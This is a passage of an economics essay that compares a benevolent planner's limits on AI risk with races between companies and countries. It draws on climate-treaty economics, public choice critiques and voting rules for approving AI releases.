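| Value of a dollar earned next year | Strictest limit that can last | Share of the planner's improvement over the race |
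|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 10 units | 67% |
| 75 cents | 8.5 units | 87% |
| 90 cents | 7.6 units | 95% |

The planner's answer shows which way to move the limit and how far it would be worth moving it. But a treaty that demanded 6 units would collapse and achieve nothing, while a limit of 8.5 could achieve most of what the planner wants. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, makes a similar argument about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. He thinks its limits were too generous, but that tightening them would not have helped unless the treaty also enforced participation and compliance.

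Inspectors also have to be able to measure the target. Jones's planner would refuse to run AI at a hazard rate above about 1.7% a year, but no instrument measures that rate. A real standard would have to limit something like computing power or test scores, and somebody would have to estimate how that relates to the hazard rate.

### Working out who must be paid

With a 2% hazard rate and *γ* at 2, the optimum under Jones's formula is no AI for the United States, but about 12 years of AI for an equally populous country with a quarter of its consumption. The formula also gives the cost of persuading the poorer country to forgo AI.

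Running AI for 12 years would raise the poorer country's average wellbeing from 3 to 4.56, after allowing for the risk of extinction. A permanent payment of 16% of US consumption would raise it just as much with no risk. Americans would also be better off, with wellbeing of 5.81 after the payment compared with 5.24 if the poorer country ran AI. They would be willing to pay up to 43% of their consumption.

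A planner for both countries would run AI for 7.6 years if money couldn't move between them. Both countries would be better off with no AI and a payment from one to the other, so an optimum calculated without payments can miss the best deal available.

An agreement like this can last only if each country prefers being in it to being outside while the others remain in. The United States would also have to credibly promise to pay for decades, and the poorer country would have to show that it wasn't secretly using AI. Blackmail is also a risk, because a country that never meant to build AI could threaten to do so to get paid.

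### Ruling policies out

A planner has advantages that no racing company or country has, including the power to stop everyone at once. If even this planner would refuse a risk, the same risk seems unacceptable in a race.

How much this rules out depends on the assumptions. With *γ* at 2, Jones's limit on a one-time risk was 4.9% for faster growth alone, but other assumptions raised it as high as 57%. Very few risks would exceed the limit under every set of assumptions. It is fairer to test a policy against its defenders' own beliefs. A company leader who expects AI to bring mainly economic growth, thinks *γ* is about 2 and puts the risk at 10% is defending a gamble that a planner with the same beliefs would refuse.

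The leader can still reply that the planner's alternative, a world without AI, isn't available. Suppose a rival's AI would pose a 20% risk of extinction, and a more careful company could reduce that to 12% by building AI first. Racing would then make the world safer, even though 12% is far more than the planner would accept. But this defense depends on a claim about the rival, which other people can question, and it doesn't excuse turning down an agreement that would slow both of them.

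### Advice to a benevolent despot

James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics, objected to treating government as a benevolent despot, a ruler who wants only to do good and faces no political obstacles. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2019) quotes a 1976 paper in which he called it "clearly wasteful" to offer advice "to a nonexistent decision-maker".

In *Public Choice*, a history of the field he helped to found, Buchanan (2003) complains that economists had compared real markets with "an idealized politics". Public choice economists assume instead that voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives, much as buyers and sellers do. A Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas profile, *James M. Buchanan* (2003), quotes his view that American politics has "no center of power" where an enlightened few can escape pressure from constituents. On this view, a president who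 knew the ideal pace for AI would still have to think about the next election, the stock market and the companies that fund campaigns.

Buchanan also rejected any single measure of welfare that exists apart from people's choices. He preferred a test from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who argued in 1896 that if everyone affected agrees to a policy, everyone must expect to gain from it. The payment to the poorer country passes this test, since each side would accept it for its own reasons. A planner's order for that country to stop might increase total wellbeing but would fail the test.

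Harold Demsetz made a related complaint in a 1969 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). He criticized economists for comparing an imperfect institution with an ideal one and then declaring the real one inefficient, which he called the nirvana approach. He thought they should compare real institutions with each other. Otherwise they tend to assume that the alternative must be better, that it costs nothing, or that people would behave differently under it. Someone who compares today's AI race with a perfectly obeyed worldwide pause can easily make all three mistakes.

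Both critics still saw a use for ideals. Buchanan accepted that a real assembly bound by Wicksell's unanimity rule would reach a stalemate, since anyone could hold out for a better deal, but he valued the rule as a benchmark for comparing institutions. Demsetz let economists use an ideal as a standard if it helped them choose among practical alternatives. Ideals may also be hard to avoid. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) calls Demsetz's own 1967 paper on property rights a perfect example of the nirvana approach.

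Milton Friedman went further in defense of ideal advice, saying that economists should recommend what ought to be done, "politics aside", instead of guessing what is politically feasible and recommending that. The passage is quoted in *What should public service economists do?* on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It. One reason to agree with Friedman is that what is feasible can change quickly. In 2023 Amodei thought slowing down made little sense, but by September 2026 he was calling for it.

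Buchanan's and Demsetz's objections apply most strongly to the second use, setting a target, because it is easy to copy the planner's number into a treaty without asking who would obey it. They apply much less to measuring the losses from a race, which isn't advice to anyone, or to looking for payments that every side would accept.

### When a go-ahead becomes a license

A planner's approval is also easy to quote without its conditions. At a hazard rate of 1% and with *γ* at 2, Jones's planner runs AI for 4.5 years and then stops, which raises average wellbeing by about 1.4%. If nobody can stop AI, the gain disappears after about 10 years, and beyond that point people would have been better off without it. If competition raises the hazard rate from 1% to 2%, the planner would not run AI at all.

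A company can't use the planner's approval to defend a race unless somebody can stop the race in time and keep the danger low. 2PM dropped a similar condition when it told executives to move fast. The planner's refusal is harder to overturn, because removing the planner's control usually makes things worse.

Jones and Bostrom state their assumptions openly and shouldn't be blamed for careless readers. But people are much more likely to repeat a percentage than the caveats around it. It would help to include the condition in the answer, by saying that at a 1% hazard rate, AI is worth running only if someone will be able to stop it within about 10 years.

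### Climate policy without a planner

Climate economists have had this problem for decades. Every country's emissions warm the whole planet, but each country sets its own policy. Early models had a single planner choose emissions for the world. *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) divided the world into regions and compared three cases: no country limits emissions, each country does what is best for itself given the others' policies, or all countries cut emissions efficiently together.

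In 2000, countries acting separately would cut emissions by 2.3%, with an average tax of $0.24 per ton of carbon. Countries acting together would cut them by 9.7%, with an average tax of $6.19. The United States acting alone would choose a tax of $0.65, and the smallest countries would choose about one cent, because almost all the benefit of their cuts would go to other countries.

The table shows the total gain to each region compared with no limits, in billions of 1990 dollars.

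| Region | Each country acts for itself | All cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Japan | 3.6 | 46.3 |
| China | 8.7 | 39.4 |
| European Union | 7.9 | 28.5 |
| Former Soviet Union | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Rest of the world | 16.5 | 224.8 |
| Total | 42.5 | 343.8 |

Cooperation is worth eight times as much as separate action, but the United States loses $2.1 billion by it. The other regions gain about $303 billion, so a payment of less than 1% of their gain would cover the American loss. The United States could ask for much more, because even with its loss covered, it might do better by staying out while everyone else cut emissions. Timing is another obstacle, because with cooperation every region except Japan would consume less in total up to 2050 than if nobody limited emissions.

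Nordhaus and Yang's planner values an extra dollar equally in every country, whereas Jones's would value it more in a poor one. They chose equal values to avoid a result that simply moved money from rich countries to poor ones. Their optimum, with full cooperation, lowered the warming expected by 2100 by only 0.22°C, from 3.06°C. The carbon tax would have been about four times as high if they had discounted future wellbeing at 1% a year instead of 3%.

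### Why treaties may achieve least when most is at stake

There is no world government to force a country to keep a climate treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, finds that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can achieve little more than the countries would by acting separately.

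Suppose identical countries each decide how much to cut emissions. Each unit cut by any country is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each member cuts 3 units in a treaty of three and 4 units in a treaty of four.

If a fourth country joined three others, total cuts would rise by 6 units, which would be worth 6 to it. But its costs would rise from 0.5 to 8, so it stays out. No more than three countries join, however many there are.

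| Countries | Possible gain per country from full cooperation | Share of the total gain that the treaty achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 8 | 45% |
| 10 | 40.5 | 12% |
| 100 | 4,900 | 0.1% |

As the number of countries grows, each has more to gain from full cooperation, but the treaty achieves a smaller share of that gain. Payments between countries, trade penalties or a threat to abandon the treaty could bring in more members. But Barrett warned in 2008 that strong trade restrictions may not be credible or legitimate, and suggested splitting the problem into separate, linked agreements.

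Countries can also leave a treaty. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* (2026) reports projections that the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement (the main climate treaty) and similar actions will erase at least 0.1°C of the progress that international efforts would have made by 2100.

### A planner's number in ordinary regulation

US agencies could count harm the way a planner would without needing a treaty. The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the harm, in dollars, from one more ton of carbon dioxide, and the US government's figures included harm to the whole world. An agency could compare that figure with what a single rule costs for each ton it prevents. If the rule costs $100 per ton and a ton does $190 of harm, the rule is worth having, whatever other countries do.

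According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began using estimates of this cost after a court ruling on fuel efficiency in 2008, and the Obama administration set up a working group in 2009 to make the estimates consistent. State governments have also used them. Friedman reports that the Biden administration used them to strengthen limits on emissions from cars, power plants, factories and oil refineries.

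A number like this stays in use only as long as the government wants it. President Trump disbanded the working group in January 2025. In May 2025, the White House told agencies to stop putting a price on climate damage unless the law plainly required it, and dropped the Biden-era figure of $190 a ton (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). Where the law does require an estimate, agencies are to count only harm within the United States unless it says otherwise, according to Argus Media.

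A government that counts only domestic harm replaces the planner's number with a single country's. Nordhaus and Yang found that the tax the United States would choose for itself was about a tenth of the cooperative one. If the same ratio held today, $190 would become about $20, and the rule that cost $100 a ton would fail a cost-benefit test.

The rollback went further in September 2026, when the EPA revoked its limits on greenhouse gases from power plants (Gross, *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial With Plan to Repeal Power Plant*, 2026). CBS News expected immediate legal challenges (*EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants*, 2026).

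Jones based his estimates of how much to spend on AI safety on the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. An April article in the New York Law Journal (2026) says that the EPA had used about $11.7 million but in January stopped putting any dollar value on lives, and it questions whether this is legal. Jones's calculation doesn't depend on what the EPA does, since people still value their lives, but an AI regulator under the same administration might not be allowed to use it.

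### Where the comparison with AI fails

The number of countries involved makes an agreement on AI look easier than one on climate change. Nearly 200 countries emit greenhouse gases, but only two lead in AI. In the treaty example, an agreement between two or three countries needs no outside enforcement, because a country that left would lose at least as much from its partners' response as it saved by leaving.

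Most other differences make cooperation harder on AI than on the climate. A country that slows its AI research may fear giving its rivals a decisive advantage, while one that cuts its emissions pays more for energy but doesn't give rivals that kind of advantage. Partial cooperation also works better for the climate, because every ton of emissions a country avoids does some good even if others keep polluting. If one lab can cause human extinction, an agreement that leaves out a single reckless lab may achieve very little.

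A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, and governments can estimate emissions from records of fuel use. There is no equivalent unit of AI danger, and a company can make its AI much more capable by improving an algorithm that nobody outside can see.

Climate damage also builds up gradually, so economists can compare their forecasts with what happens. Their estimates have still changed a lot. Nordhaus and Yang's tax of $6.19 a ton of carbon is about $1.70 a ton of carbon dioxide. After adjusting for inflation, the $190 figure is more than 50 times as high, partly because it applies to later emissions. Estimates of the danger from AI rest on much less evidence, and nobody could correct them after an extinction.

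Self-interest may help more with AI than with climate change. Most of the benefits of cutting emissions go to people in other countries or later decades, while an AI catastrophe could kill the people now deciding how fast to develop AI.

### Creating the missing decider

Another response is to give somebody the planner's power. The leading AI companies could merge their work into one project, or governments could create an international body with the authority to limit advanced AI everywhere. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it.

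A merger would remove the race between its members. In the invented model based on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' work, replacing six companies with one lowers the risk of doom from 28.1% to 13.7%. But whoever controls the only advanced AI might use it to seize power. If a takeover could happen only after a merger and would be as bad as extinction, the merger would be worthwhile only when the chance of a takeover, once doom has been avoided, was below 17%. If a takeover would be half as bad as extinction, the limit would be 33%. A race could also leave its winner with too much power, so these limits should be compared with how much a merger would add to that danger.

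Public choice economists would expect a fight over such a project. Buchanan describes their theory of rent seeking, the effort people put into capturing gains that governments hand out. In an example from his co-author Gordon Tullock, farmers vote for repairs to their own local roads at everyone's expense and end up paying for far too many. Control over the world's only advanced AI would be worth far more than road repairs, so companies and governments would spend heavily to get it.

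A single decider can also be wrong. Suppose anyone who judges a new AI system has a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, and the same chance of mistaking a safe system for a dangerous one. The table shows how often each arrangement fails if five judges err independently.

| Who can allow the system | Chance of allowing a dangerous one | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
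| One decider | 10% | 10% |
| Any of five, acting alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of five together | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Letting each company decide separately is the worst arrangement when one release could be fatal, because the most optimistic company decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. For less dangerous products, separate decisions have an advantage, because one company can show that the others were too cautious. Requiring three of the five companies to agree works well against both dangerous releases and excessive caution, but only if the companies think independently. If all five rely on the same tests, they will make the same mistakes, and a vote is no better than a single decider.

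The voting rule also affects who has power. Buchanan worried that majorities would exploit minorities, and Wicksell suggested requiring something like five-sixths of the votes. But in an AI race, a body that needs five-sixths to impose a limit will often do nothing, and the race will continue. Governments could reverse the default, so that no one may develop AI beyond an agreed level unless five-sixths of the members approve. A minority could then block a dangerous step, but it could also block a useful one or demand something in return for its vote.

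An international body could also inspect AI companies and set limits without building any AI. It would have much less power to abuse than a merged project, but it would have no way to force a powerful country to obey, so its limits would have to be self-enforcing. The treaty example gives some hope that they could be if only two or three countries matter, but it assumes that each country can see what the others are doing.
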